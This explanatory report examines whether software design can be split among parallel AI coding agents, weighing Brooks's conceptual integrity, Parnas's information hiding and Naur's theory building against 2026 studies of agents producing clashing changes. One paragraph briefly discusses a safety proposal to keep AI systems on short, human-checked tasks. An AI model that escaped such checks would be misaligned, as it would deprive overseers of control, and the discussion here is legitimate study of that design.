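# Conceptual integrity, modular design and the limits on dividing design work among AI agents

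## What it means to divide a design among AI agents

Most large programs have many developers, who have to divide the work. Typing the code is fairly easy to divide, but design is harder because some decisions affect more than one part of the program. Software engineers call those decisions the program's architecture, and they say a program has conceptual integrity when all its parts follow one consistent set of design ideas. Since the 1960s they have argued about whether a group can build such a program if none of its members knows the whole design. The argument matters again because AI coding products now split one programming job among several AI models that work at the same time.

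*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with code that sorts a list. One programmer wants the sorting to ignore capital letters, and another wants an option to sort in descending order. Each gives the request to a different AI model, and neither model sees the other request. In Python, the first model might replace `sorted(names)` with `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`, while the second replaces the same code with `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Each change does what its own programmer asked. But if somebody combines the changes by keeping only one version, the other programmer's feature is lost, and if the combined program runs both in turn, the later sort undoes the earlier one. Anyone who had seen both requests could easily write the correct version, `sorted(names, key=str.lower,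 reverse=descending)`.

That example is a sketch, but the same researchers also work through a real one. Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, has a function that checks whether text is a legal variable name. One request was for stricter rules that reject letters outside the basic English set and the words True, False and None. The other was for an option to accept names joined by dots, such as `foo.bar`. Working separately, one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the function's body without the option, while another added the option to the old body. Each version passed the tests for its own request. Git, the program most developers use to track and merge changes, reported a conflict, and two other ways of merging the changes also failed. A correct version is short and works by splitting a dotted name at the dots and applying the strict rules to each piece. A single copy of the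 model produced a working solution when given both requests.

Git gave a warning in that case, but *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two changes that merge without a warning and still give wrong results. One worker speeds up a shop's program by adding a cache, which stores prices the program has already looked up in the database, and makes the existing update function clear the stored copy whenever a price changes. A second worker adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them straight to the database. If someone looks up a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the program still returns 100. Every price change now has to clear the stored copy, but the second worker could not see the first worker's change and had no way to know this. Nobody knows how often this happens in daily work. Both research teams built test cases to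 provoke such clashes, and when Xia and colleagues ran agents on pairs of changes that people had already reviewed, they found one clash in 834 runs.

### The vocabulary

*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) gives an example small enough to explain the usual terms. A user asks an AI for a program that stores bookmarks, and the AI splits the job into three files. One keeps the links in a database, one holds the rules for what a user may enter, and one answers web requests.

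Each file here is a module, a part of a system for which one worker or group is responsible. An interface is everything that one module may assume about another. The storage file's interface includes the names of its functions, what the caller must supply and what the functions return. It also includes facts that may be unwritten, such as whether the links are returned in date order. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces a change in another or breaks it. If the worker on the storage file renames a function and the web file still calls the old name, the web file breaks, so the two are coupled at that point. Integration is joining separately made parts into one working system, and it is often when somebody first notices a wrong assumption.

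An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents, which decide for themselves which actions to take and when, with assistants, which only answer a programmer's prompts. To work as an agent, a model needs a layer of software around it, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes. This layer supplies the tools, memory and a closed-off place to run code, and it feeds the results back to the model so that it can choose its next step.

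A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, in a separate conversation, to do one part of its task. An orchestrator is an agent that sees the whole task, divides it among subagents and combines their results. In Osmani's example, the orchestrator starts the subagents for storage and for input rules at the same time. Each writes a short report on what it has built. The subagent for the web file waits to read both reports before it begins, so it learns the other two subagents' interfaces from them.

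In this report, the holder of the design is the person, small group or AI that knows the whole design and decides what fits it. An orchestrator may be the holder, but it could instead hand out pieces of the design and collect them without understanding how they affect each other.

### What there is to divide

Splitting up a software project can mean any of three things, and people often agree about one while arguing about another.

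The easiest work to divide is writing code to a settled design. Suppose a company wants to replace an outdated function in 500 files, and an engineer has already decided what will replace it and how. Thirty agents can each take a share of the files. They will make some mistakes, but they don't need to agree on anything with each other, and nobody seriously disputes that agents can divide this kind of work.

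A worker who designs the inside of a part still has choices to make. For example, the subagent responsible for storage in the bookmarks program has to decide what tables the database contains and how to search them. Other workers can ignore these choices if their effects stay inside the part. Whether they do is disputed, and the price cache shows why. Once the cache was added, every other piece of code that changes a price had to take it into account, even though adding a cache looks like a private improvement to the way the program reads prices.

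Deciding the architecture is the hardest of the three to divide among agents, because the decisions belong to no single part. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave a team of agents an invoice calculation of eight steps, with one step each. All ten runs failed on whether to round at every step or once at the end, which the agents discussed every time but never agreed on. Two charges of 1.004, for example, come to 2.00 if the program rounds each of them and 2.01 if it rounds only their sum. Destefanis and Aste think the runs failed because the rule lay on the boundary between two agents and neither was responsible for it. Newer models have overtaken the one they used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the failure rate may well have changed, but an agent would still have needed to be responsible for the rounding rule.

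The disagreement in the rest of the field is about the last two kinds of division. A company's report that dozens of agents worked on one program can obscure this, because the number of agents does not show how much each one had to decide.

### How coding products hand out work

By March 2026, subagents were "widely supported" in coding products, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely. The products all use much the same basic arrangement. A person describes a job to a main agent, which splits it into pieces, starts a subagent on each piece with a written brief, waits for the results, and combines them.

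One reason to divide work among agents is speed. Another is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Search results, logs and error messages fill it up, and OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for users of its coding agent Codex, warns that a session can become less reliable as they accumulate. It recommends moving the work that produces this material to subagents and keeping the main agent on "requirements, decisions, and final outputs", which makes the main agent the natural place to keep the design.

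The subagents have much less information. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in its own context window, under its own instructions, and returns only a summary. It usually also loads a file of standing notes about the project. It does not normally receive the earlier conversation in which the person and the main agent settled the design, so the main agent has to put anything the subagent needs from it in the brief. Alternatively, the main agent can start a forked subagent, which begins with a copy of the entire conversation.

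OpenAI offers developers a version in which the main agent can send its subagents more information, give them more work or interrupt them, and in which subagents can start their own subagents. By default, three subagents can work at a time, with no fixed limit on the total. OpenAI recommends using a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, or when several agents would compete to change the same thing. At the setting called Ultra, ChatGPT can decide to divide the work itself when it judges that parallel work would help. At most other settings, the user has to ask it to delegate.

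Agents that edit the same files at the same time can overwrite each other's work, and the common protection is to give each agent its own copy of the code. In Claude Code the copy is a worktree, which Anthropic defines as a separate working directory with its own files and branch. A branch is a line of changes that stays separate from the main version until somebody merges it. By default, a new worktree starts from the project's shared main version, so it lacks any work that hasn't been uploaded. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that has the main agent split a large change among 5 to 30 subagents. Each subagent works in its own worktree and submits its result as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged.

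Giving each worker a separate copy of the code protects their files but doesn't keep their decisions consistent. In the price example, the shop would still have charged 100 even if both workers had had perfect copies. Isolation may even make such a clash harder to catch early, because neither worker sees the other's code until integration. Fu and colleagues list conflicts of meaning between agents that share a program as an open problem in the field.

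Other arrangements give the main agent less control. In Anthropic's agent teams, which are still experimental, a lead agent assigns the work, but its teammates also write to each other directly. The teammates do not get separate worktrees, so the lead or the user has to give each one different files. In a "dynamic workflow", a script holds the plan and runs the subagents. An engineer can also divide the work by hand and run several full Claude Code sessions side by side. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a lesson for engineers, describes these sessions as having no information about each other and only the engineer in common. It recommends giving tasks that share files to one session, to be done one after another. It also recommends starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while review keeps up.

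In nearly all of these set-ups, some person or agent can see the whole job. Mediratta and colleagues consider the case where none can. In a large organisation, thousands of programmers may each send an agent to work on the same codebase for their own reasons, and the researchers argue that collecting all those requests in one orchestrator would be impractical.

### What is in dispute

The answer also matters for AI safety. One proposal for using capable AI systems safely is to give them short tasks that a person specifies and then checks, instead of goals that they pursue on their own for a long time. The proposal can apply to software only if hard design work can be divided into such tasks. If it can't, someone has to carry the design from beginning to end, and an AI doing so would have the kind of long assignment that the proposal was meant to avoid.

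Software engineers had worked out most of the positions on dividing design work long before any AI could write a program. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, held that a good design must come from one mind, or from a very few minds in agreement. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that many people can share the work if each part hides a design decision from the others. Melvin Conway, a programmer, claimed that a system's structure copies the pattern of communication among its makers, so whoever divides the workers has already started to design. A fourth view, familiar from open-source software, is that coherence can arise without a chief designer.

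These views lead to different expectations about AI agents, and recent evidence bears on four questions between them:

- Can written specifications, or messages between agents, take the place of knowing the whole design?
- Do several agents build a better program than one agent does?
- Can tests and reviews show that a design has lost its coherence, even while the program still works?
- If somebody must hold the design, can a person still do it, or does it have to be an AI?

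## Brooks's case that one mind must hold the design

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then, in 1964, took charge of their operating system, OS/360. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) tried to explain why managing the software had been so different from managing the hardware. He concluded that dividing the labour causes problems in large programming projects that small ones don't have, and that the critical need is to preserve the product's conceptual integrity. In *Mythical Man Month* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler found some of the book outdated but called conceptual integrity perhaps its most enduring lesson.

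### From ease of use to a single designer

Brooks makes the core of his argument in the chapter *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*. He starts from the purpose of a programming system, which is to make a computer easy to use. Each added function saves somebody some work, but it also gives users something more to learn, remember or look up in a manual. Brooks therefore judges a design by how much it can do relative to the conceptual complexity its users face. The builders of OS/360 were proud that it had the most functions of any operating system, while the builders of a rival system for the PDP-10 computer were proud of its simplicity. Brooks thought each group had pursued only half of the goal.

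Consistency helps because a user who has learned one part of a consistent system can guess how the rest works. Suppose a file manager's copy command takes the old file's name first and its move command takes the new name first. Either order would be fine if both commands used it, but because they differ, users have to look up each command, and someone who guesses wrong can overwrite a file. Brooks wants every part of a system to reflect the same philosophy, down to the grammar of its commands. He would therefore leave out a good feature if it didn't fit the system's basic concepts, a rule that many engineers would find hard to follow. If many good ideas didn't fit, he would scrap the system and start again with different concepts.

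Brooks next says that a consistent design must come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". This is the step in his argument that matters most for dividing work. He hardly defends it there, but two reasons for it appear in other chapters.

One reason is the number of small decisions. About ten people contributed ideas to the System/360 manual, but only two wrote it. They had to decide, for example, how each operation of the computer would set the condition code, a short record of how the operation had turned out. None of these choices deserved a debate, but they all had to follow the same principle, and that is easiest when one person makes them all. The other reason is that equal partners have to settle their disagreements by talking or by compromise, and a compromise between two ideas may well leave some of each in the product. The partners also have interests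 of their own, because each is responsible for a different part and wants memory for it.

Still, this step is weaker than the first. Decisions must agree with each other to be consistent, but it doesn't follow that one person must make them all. Several people might reach the same result by following a rule agreed in advance, and supporters of modular design and of open-source development have each proposed ways to do this. Brooks's own manual had ten contributors, and it seems to show that a small group can design together if someone has the last word on how the decisions fit.

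### Separating the architecture from the implementation

Brooks needed a way to keep the designers few and still employ hundreds of programmers, so he separated architecture, which determines what happens, from implementation, which determines how. In an example he borrowed from his colleague Gerry Blaauw, the architecture of a clock consists of its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned it can tell the time from a wristwatch or a church tower. The implementation is the mechanism inside the case that drives the hands, and a clockmaker can choose among many mechanisms without changing how the clock is read. Similarly, IBM's System/360 had a single architecture and about nine models that implemented it in quite different ways.

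Programmers objected that this would make the architects an aristocracy and leave everyone else with the dull work. Brooks partly accepted the charge of aristocracy, writing that "someone must control the concepts", and saw no need to apologise for it. He denied that the remaining work was dull, because working out how to build something within a fixed architecture takes as much invention as specifying it. He thought a fixed architecture even helped, since a group without one spends most of its thought on architectural debates. For this reason, a team at Cornell University that built a compiler decided to implement the language "unchanged and unimproved".

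Brooks defines architecture more narrowly than most engineers do today. He means the complete specification of what the user sees, roughly the contents of the manual. This leaves out internal rules, such as the shop program's need to clear the stored price after every change. He partly fills this gap in a later chapter, where a "technical director" also identifies the system's parts and sketches its internal structure. Anyone who divides a program among AI agents needs this wider job done, because agents make conflicting decisions about the program's internals as well as about what the user sees.

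### The OS/360 decision

Brooks's main evidence is a decision of his own that he regretted. The schedule for OS/360 allowed seven months to write the external specifications. The architecture manager had 10 good people and wanted ten months. The manager implementing the control program, the core of the system, had 150 people. He said that his team could do the job on schedule with the architects coordinating, and would otherwise sit idle for ten months. The architecture manager replied that the larger group would also finish three months late, and that its work would be much worse.

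Brooks gave the job to the 150, mainly because of the schedule and the appeal of putting them all to work. He says the architecture manager was right on both counts, so the 150 took about as long as the ten had asked for. The lack of conceptual integrity also made the system much more expensive to build and change, and Brooks estimated that it added a year to debugging.

This story is limited evidence for Brooks's case. The ten architects never wrote their version, so nobody knows whether they would have met their own estimate, and the extra year is Brooks's judgement. He also attributes some of the project's trouble to the fact that most of the designers of OS/360 were working on their second operating system. He thinks designers tend to overload a second system with every idea they held back from the first. For example, OS/360 permanently reserved 26 bytes of scarce memory to handle 31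 December correctly in leap years, a job Brooks would have left to the computer's operator. Ten architects working on their second system could easily have made the same mistake.

Brooks thought that implementers need not sit idle, because they could start work long before the specifications were complete. If they know roughly what the system will do, how fast it must run and how much memory it may use, they can begin to design tables and algorithms and build their tools, as long as they keep talking to the architect.

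That conversation has to go on for the whole project. Brooks calls the written manual necessary but not sufficient, and describes what else the System/360 architects did. They met the implementers for half a day every week, and if they could not agree, the chief architect decided. Programmers who were unsure what the manual meant were supposed to telephone an architect instead of guessing. The architects logged every question and answer and sent everyone copies of the logs each week. A yearly session of about two weeks settled some 200 remaining complaints and open questions.

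### Counting the conversations

According to Brooks, adding people to a project creates two kinds of extra work, training and communication. Training grows in proportion to the number of workers, but communication grows faster. If every worker's part has to fit every other worker's part, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate. Five workers form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, so a team four times as large has nineteen times as many pairs. This is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

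If one member of the group is the architect and all coordination goes through that person, the number of links is only *n* − 1, or 4 for five workers and 19 for twenty. The architect of the larger group has to deal with 19 people, as everyone would if each pair coordinated directly, but the other 19 now have one link each and can spend their time on their own parts. The drawback is that every question involving two parts has to wait for the architect.

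The formula assumes that every part affects every other part, but many don't. Brooks reports figures from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM who studied nine large systems. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year where there were very few interactions among them and their parts of the system, 5,000 where there were some, and 1,500 where there were many. These figures fit the idea that coordination slows programmers down, although systems with many interactions may also have been harder to write for other reasons. They also suggest that a designer can avoid much of this slowdown by dividing a system well, which is the subject of David Parnas's work on modules.

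A project can also try to tell everyone everything instead of reducing the number of links. OS/360 gave every programmer a copy of a workbook containing all the project's documents. In less than six months the workbook was about five feet thick, and the changes averaged some 150 pages a day. The project then moved it to microfiche, small sheets of film that hold many miniature pages. Brooks still preferred sharing everything to Parnas's proposal that programmers should not see inside each other's modules, which Brooks thought risked disaster. Twenty years later, in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) wrote that he had been wrong about this and Parnas had been right.

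AI agents can read a five-foot workbook much faster than a person can, and a message between two agents takes seconds. But the formula also gives the number of pairs of workers who may be making different assumptions without knowing it. Faster messages don't reduce that number, because an agent has to realise there is something to ask before it can send one.

### The surgical team

Brooks would have liked to give the whole job to a few excellent people, but he calculates in the book that they would take too long. He assumes that ten programmers are each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and that having so few people to coordinate makes them seven times as productive again. OS/360 took 5,000 person-years, so they would need 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, and the system might well be obsolete by then.

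The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed a way to add people to a team without adding designers. He suggested organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person cuts and the others help, instead of the usual team, in which everyone cuts. Brooks describes such a team of ten people. The surgeon, or chief programmer, writes the specification, then designs, codes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues with the surgeon about the design but has no power to decide. An administrator handles money and staff, an editor improves the documentation, and each of these two has a secretary. A clerk keeps the records, a toolsmith looks after the software tools, and a tester devises test cases. The tenth member, the "language lawyer", knows the obscure features of the programming language.

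The surgeon and copilot both know the whole program, and the surgeon decides when they disagree, whereas two equal partners would normally divide the program between them. OpenAI's advice to keep decisions with the main agent is broadly similar. Products that give each subagent its own part of the program to design are closer to the partnership that Mills wanted to replace.

Brooks could cite only one trial of the surgical team, a small project with "phenomenally good results", and he knew that ten people could not build an OS/360. For larger systems, he proposed using many such teams. Twenty teams would employ 200 people, but only the 20 surgeons would need to coordinate, which cuts the number of possible pairs from 19,900 to 190. A system architect above them would design the whole system from the top down and leave the implementation to the teams.

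Brooks later extended the plan to products whose architecture is too big for one person. A master architect divides the product where the connections between its parts are fewest and easiest to define, and gives each part an architect who reports to the master. The master knows how the parts fit together and has the authority to settle disputes, but has to trust others about what is inside each part, so "one mind" no longer means one person who knows everything. This works only if what happens inside a part rarely matters elsewhere.

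### Essential complexity

Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that better tools could help with only part of the difficulty of building software, which suggests that they would not make all this unnecessary. Essential complexity belongs to the problem and its concepts, so it remains whatever tools programmers use. In a payroll program, it includes the tax rules, their exceptions and the ways they affect each other. Accidental complexity comes from the tools and the way people work, such as an awkward programming language or a long wait for test results. Brooks used "accidental" to mean not inherent in the problem, rather than arising by chance. He thought the great advances of earlier decades had mostly removed accidental difficulties, and that the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

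Brooks argues that a description of a program that leaves out its complexity often leaves out its essence. Physicists can treat a planet as a single point when they calculate its orbit, because its mountains don't affect the answer. Programs often have no details that can be safely ignored. In the shop example, a worker might have had an accurate summary saying that one function looks up prices and another updates them, but it would have omitted the stored copy that caused the error. Every subagent relies on some such summary of the code outside its own task, and whoever writes the summary has to know in advance which details will matter. Diagrams only partly solve this problem, because, as Brooks points out, a program has several overlapping structures, such as the flow of data and the order of events, and no single drawing captures them all.

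The second claim is that clients cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly before they have tried some version of it. They don't know in enough detail what they want, and they usually don't know which questions to answer. Brooks recommended building prototypes and then growing the system a little at a time, so there is always a working version. He reported that his student teams could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build in the traditional way.

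This fits poorly with his earlier advice to have a few architects write the specifications, since those specifications are bound to be wrong in places. But it strengthens the case for having someone hold the design. An architect could write 20 briefs and leave only if the design were complete at the start. If users will change their minds after the first version, somebody has to work out which of the 20 pieces each change affects.

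### The limit on speeding up the work

*No Silver Bullet* also contains a piece of arithmetic that people often apply to AI. Let *e* be the share of all effort that goes into essential work. The remaining share, 1 − *e*, is accidental. If a tool makes the accidental work *s* times as fast, a job that used to take one unit of time now takes

*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*.

However large *s* becomes, the time never falls below *e*, so the job can speed up by at most a factor of 1/*e*. If half the effort is essential, the limit is 2. A tenfold improvement is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the effort is accidental. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, a chapter he added to his book in 1995, Brooks put the accidental share at half or less. He called this an opinion and said measurement could in principle settle the question.

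Dan Luu, a programmer, thinks that nobody can know the essential share in advance. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, he describes a job in which he searched a huge store of data about his company's software and plotted the results. He believes that less than 1% of the complexity he dealt with was essential, which would put the limit above 100. In 1986 the job would have been so impractical that nobody would have counted it as a programming problem. Luu also points to tools that Brooks did not foresee. The Windows 2000 team had about 1,400 developers but could merge at most about 100 changes a day because its version control system was so poor. Later tools removed much of that delay. Luu's examples are mostly jobs in data analysis and operations, where a simple concept may need a complicated implementation, so his 1% may not apply to the design of an operating system. But he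 argues persuasively that Brooks's estimate of one-half was not a safe basis for a forecast.

The limit changes again if AI does some of the essential work. If half the effort is essential, and AI eliminates the accidental half and does the essential half five times as fast, the job takes 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 of the original time and is ten times as fast. If AI instead does its part of the essential work instantly and leaves a share *h* to a person who works at the old speed, the limit is 1/(*eh*), which is again 10 if the essential share *e* is one-half and *h* is one-fifth. The work left to people then limits the speed. Brooks expected little from the artificial intelligence of 1986, mainly advice for inexperienced programmers. Agents now choose data structures and divide programs into parts, which is essential work by his definition, so his arithmetic no longer sets a limit on what AI can add.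 The calculation also covers only speed, and twenty agents could do the essential work very quickly and still produce a design that doesn't fit together.

### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a document cannot replace the person in charge of a design, because that person cannot write down everything they know about it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) says that programmers mainly produce a theory, and that the program and its documents are secondary. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

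His main example concerns two groups, A and B. Group A had written a successful compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B had the full annotated program text and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask A for advice. A's members saw at once that several of B's major proposals for the new features ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure and added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. They offered simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so many shapeless additions surrounded it that it was no longer useful.

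Naur thinks that the programmers in A knew three kinds of thing that documents could not fully convey. They could explain how each part of the program related to the world outside it and why each part was the way it was. They could also judge how a new demand resembled something the program already did, and so where it belonged. He compares this last ability to recognising a face or a tune, which people do without being able to state the rules. He concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that a new team cannot recover the theory from the documents alone. Naur would usually prefer the new team to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

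Brooks knew of perhaps half a dozen similar cases, in which a company moved a project from one laboratory to another. None of the moves succeeded. The new team always started over, even though it had good documentation and some people from the old team. Brooks blamed the break-up of a close-knit team, so his cases support Naur's prediction but don't confirm Naur's explanation.

The compiler case is less conclusive than Naur suggests. Naur himself says the documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so the knowledge was at least partly on paper, and B failed to see when to use it. That failure was due as much to B's reading as to the limits of writing, and a better reader might have done better. *Holding A Theory*, an essay that applies Naur's idea to language models, takes a middle position. Traces in the code, such as the way one piece refers to another, convey part of a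 program's theory. According to the essay, language models lack the theory and tend to extend programs in odd ways, but they are extraordinarily good at following these traces.

A subagent that starts with a short brief is in much the same position as group B, except that it may not be able to ask questions of the agent that made the design. Naur's case therefore gives some reason to keep that agent available to answer questions and review proposals. It doesn't give a reason to have only one such agent, because group A was a team and Naur says that several programmers can share the theory.

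### The Mythical Agent-Month

In *The Mythical Agent-Month* (2026), the programmer Wes McKinney applies Brooks's ideas to his own work with AI. He runs several coding agents in parallel, hardly writes code himself any more and uses more than 10 billion tokens a month (a token is a word or a piece of one). He considers agents probably the most powerful tool ever made against accidental complexity, but finds them weaker at essential design problems, which often have no earlier example to follow. His agents also add accidental complexity by proposing elaborate solutions where a simple one would do and writing a lot of defensive code that real users rarely need.

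The trouble grows with the size of the program. As two of McKinney's projects approached 100,000 lines, the agents began to repeat themselves without making progress and had difficulty with the bloated code that earlier agents had written. He expects the work to start breaking down after another 100,000 or 200,000 lines, and says that his colleagues at the software company Posit have seen agents struggle much more in programs of over a million lines. He thinks Brooks's coordination problem has changed. Fewer people need to talk to each other, but separate agent sessions may produce contradictory plans that a person has to reconcile. Agents can generate new features with almost no effort, so he sees refusing features as the last way to keep a program maintainable. He concludes that the scarce skills are design, taste and the ability to keep a project's conceptual model in mind.

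McKinney's account covers one experienced user and doesn't compare his projects with similar ones built by a single agent or a human team. The bloat could come from dividing the work, the habits of the particular models or too little review, and his account can't separate these. Models have also improved quickly during 2026. He says the problems may look quaint within two years, and even wonders whether he is trying to justify his own continued relevance. He expects the main point to last because deciding what to build was the hard part long before AI, and he doesn't see how a perfect coding agent would change that. But an AI may also become good at deciding what to build, and Brooks's distinction gives no reason to think it can't.

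### What Brooks's cases support

Brooks kept this view for the rest of his career. In *The Design of Design* (2010), he wrote that collaboration helps people find out what users need, explore alternatives and review a design, but works badly for the designing itself, except in pairs. He had added little evidence by then. Luu complains that the book reuses examples from Brooks's earlier writing and that most of its new material comes from a house Brooks built.

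Some of Brooks's own examples also count both for and against his case. He cites the Stretch, an earlier IBM computer, as a great success of separating architecture from implementation, but elsewhere he describes it as an overloaded design that gave many people an outlet for ideas they had been saving up. Having architects in charge evidently doesn't guarantee restraint. His model of unity is the cathedral at Reims, where one man conceived the plan and eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to respect it. The original designer was dead for most of that time, so the cathedral's unity must have depended largely on the plan and the builders' willingness to follow it. Linux, an open-source operating system, is a more recent challenge to the idea that a large system needs one mind behind it.

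The cases support fairly well the idea that somebody has to be able to decide what belongs in the system as a whole. System/360 had such a person or small group, but OS/360 lacked one when its specifications were written. Naur's group A did this job for the compiler until the group lost contact with the people changing the compiler.

None of this shows that the one who decides must be human. Naur says that a program's theory is inseparable from human beings, but his evidence is about what people failed to learn from documents, and he had no non-human programmers to compare them with. Brooks's reasons apply to any worker that can know the whole design and has the authority to refuse a change, and an orchestrator could meet both conditions.

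Using the same model everywhere would not be enough, however. The two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 in the Ansible example were surely more alike than any two architects at IBM, yet their changes clashed because each had seen only one request. So for AI agents, Brooks's "one mind" has to mean shared knowledge of the design, which copies of a model don't automatically have.

An AI in this position would still need people for one part of the job, learning what users want. Brooks's architect represents the user, and users often can't say what they want until they have tried something. An AI could build versions for them to try much faster than Brooks's teams did, but it would have to wait for their reactions before it knew which design to keep.

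## Parnas's case that a design can be divided by what each part hides

Brooks wanted to keep the number of designers small, while David Parnas looked for a way to divide a design so that its makers would need to communicate little. In his lecture slides *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas traces the idea to a lunch at the Dutch company Philips. A compiler expert and a database expert had to agree on the format of a control block, a small record that both their programs would use, and they wrote it on a napkin. Somebody copied the napkin and filed the copy. The format later changed but the filed copy did not, and the two programs failed to work together.

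Parnas concluded that the experts should not have shared the format, though a better filing system might have helped. One module should have contained the format, and both programs should have used that module's functions without depending on how it arranged the record. This is information hiding, the rule that each module should hide from all other modules one design decision that could change.

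The rule is about people as much as code. Cunningham points out in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas* that Parnas defined modules by who is responsible for them and interfaces by what programmers assume, while most programmers think of modules only as units of code and interfaces only as lists of functions.

### The keyword index

A keyword index lets a reader look up a title under any of its words. The program takes a list of lines and makes every "circular shift" of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the lines "green tea" and "red apple pie", it would print:

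- apple pie red
- green tea
- pie red apple
- red apple pie
- tea green

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing this program. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, so there is no need to divide it, but Parnas treated it as a large project because a real large project would have been too long to describe.

Parnas thought most programmers would make each processing step a module. An input module reads the lines into memory, packing four characters into each unit. It marks the end of every word with a spare character and keeps a table of the addresses where the lines start. A shifting module then makes a second table that gives, for each shift, the number of the original line and the address of the shift's first character. An alphabetizing module makes a third table with the same entries in alphabetical order,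 and an output module uses the tables to print the index. A fifth module, master control, runs the other four in turn.

Parnas's alternative has six modules. Line storage keeps the lines, and the other modules can reach them only through its functions. For example, `CHAR(r, w, c)` returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. The input module reads the lines and passes them to line storage. The circular shifter has similar functions for shifts. `CSCHAR(i, w, c)` returns character *c* of word *w* in the *i*th shift, whether or not the program has stored that shift in full. The alphabetizer's function `ITH(i)` returns the number of the shift that comes *i*th in alphabetical order. Output and master control do much the same jobs as before.

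Both designs can use the same tables and algorithms, and the finished programs could even be identical. The difference lies in what people have to know while they write or change them. Parnas listed five decisions that might well change:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the step-based design | Modules affected in the information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
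| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting the whole list once, before any output | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

In the information-hiding design, each of these changes affects only one module. But Parnas chose both the changes and the modules, so the table shows how well hiding works when the designer has guessed correctly what will change.

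The step-based design appeals to designers because it follows the order in which the program runs. The team of agents that failed to agree on a rounding rule for invoices used such a design, with one agent for each step of the calculation. Under Parnas's rule, a single module would do all the arithmetic on money, every step would use it, and one agent would be responsible for rounding.

His approach could also have prevented the wrong price in the shop program. Parnas recommends keeping a data structure in the same module as all the procedures that read or modify it. In the shop program, one module would have contained both the stored copies of prices and all the code that writes prices to the database. The second worker would then have had to change the prices through that module, which could have cleared the old copies.

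### What an agent would need to know

Suppose an orchestrator gives a subagent the job of writing the alphabetizing module. In the step-based design, the brief would have to explain at least:

- how the input module packs characters into memory, and which character marks the end of a word;
- where to find the table of line addresses, and how to read it;
- what the two numbers in each entry of the shift table mean, and how a shift continues from the start of a line after reaching its end;
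- that both tables will be complete before alphabetizing starts;
- that the new table must have the same format as the shift table, and must be complete before output starts.

In the information-hiding design, the brief would instead explain:

- which functions return the number of shifts, the number of words in a shift, the length of a word and a single character;
- that these functions work only after a call to `CSSETUP`, which prepares the shifts;
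- that the new module must provide `ALPH`, which prepares the alphabetical order, and `ITH`, which gives access to it;
- what order the alphabet has, and which error routine to call if somebody asks for an entry that doesn't exist.

Parnas (1971) wrote specifications of this second kind in an earlier report with the same title. The alphabetizer's specification requires `ITH` to cover all the shifts and put them in the right order, but leaves the sorting method to the programmer.

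The second brief stays correct for longer than the first, though it isn't much shorter, and Parnas's formal specifications run to several pages. If the storage agent decides halfway through to pack the characters differently, the second brief is still correct, but the first becomes wrong, as the napkin did, and the alphabetizing agent may not find out until integration. Work can also start sooner with the second brief, because the functions' names and arguments are fairly easy to settle. In the step-based design, all the groups have to work out the tables together, since the speed of every module depends on them.

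Parnas says that both of his designs consist of decisions that people must make before independent work can begin. He calls these decisions "system level" because they affect more than one module, and they make up a program's architecture. His paper therefore explains how to choose an architecture that lets several workers do the rest separately, but not how to divide the architecture itself among them.

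Parnas himself got part of this wrong, even in a program as small as the keyword index. His specification for the circular shifter required all the shifts of one line to come before those of the next, starting with the original line. The other modules required only that every shift appear once and that its source line be identifiable. By fixing the order, Parnas had ruled out a design in which the shifter produces the shifts already in alphabetical order and the alphabetizer has nothing to do. He called this a "design error" that he had noticed in hindsight. No test would have revealed it, because the program would still have worked, and it would have mattered only when somebody wanted the design it excluded.

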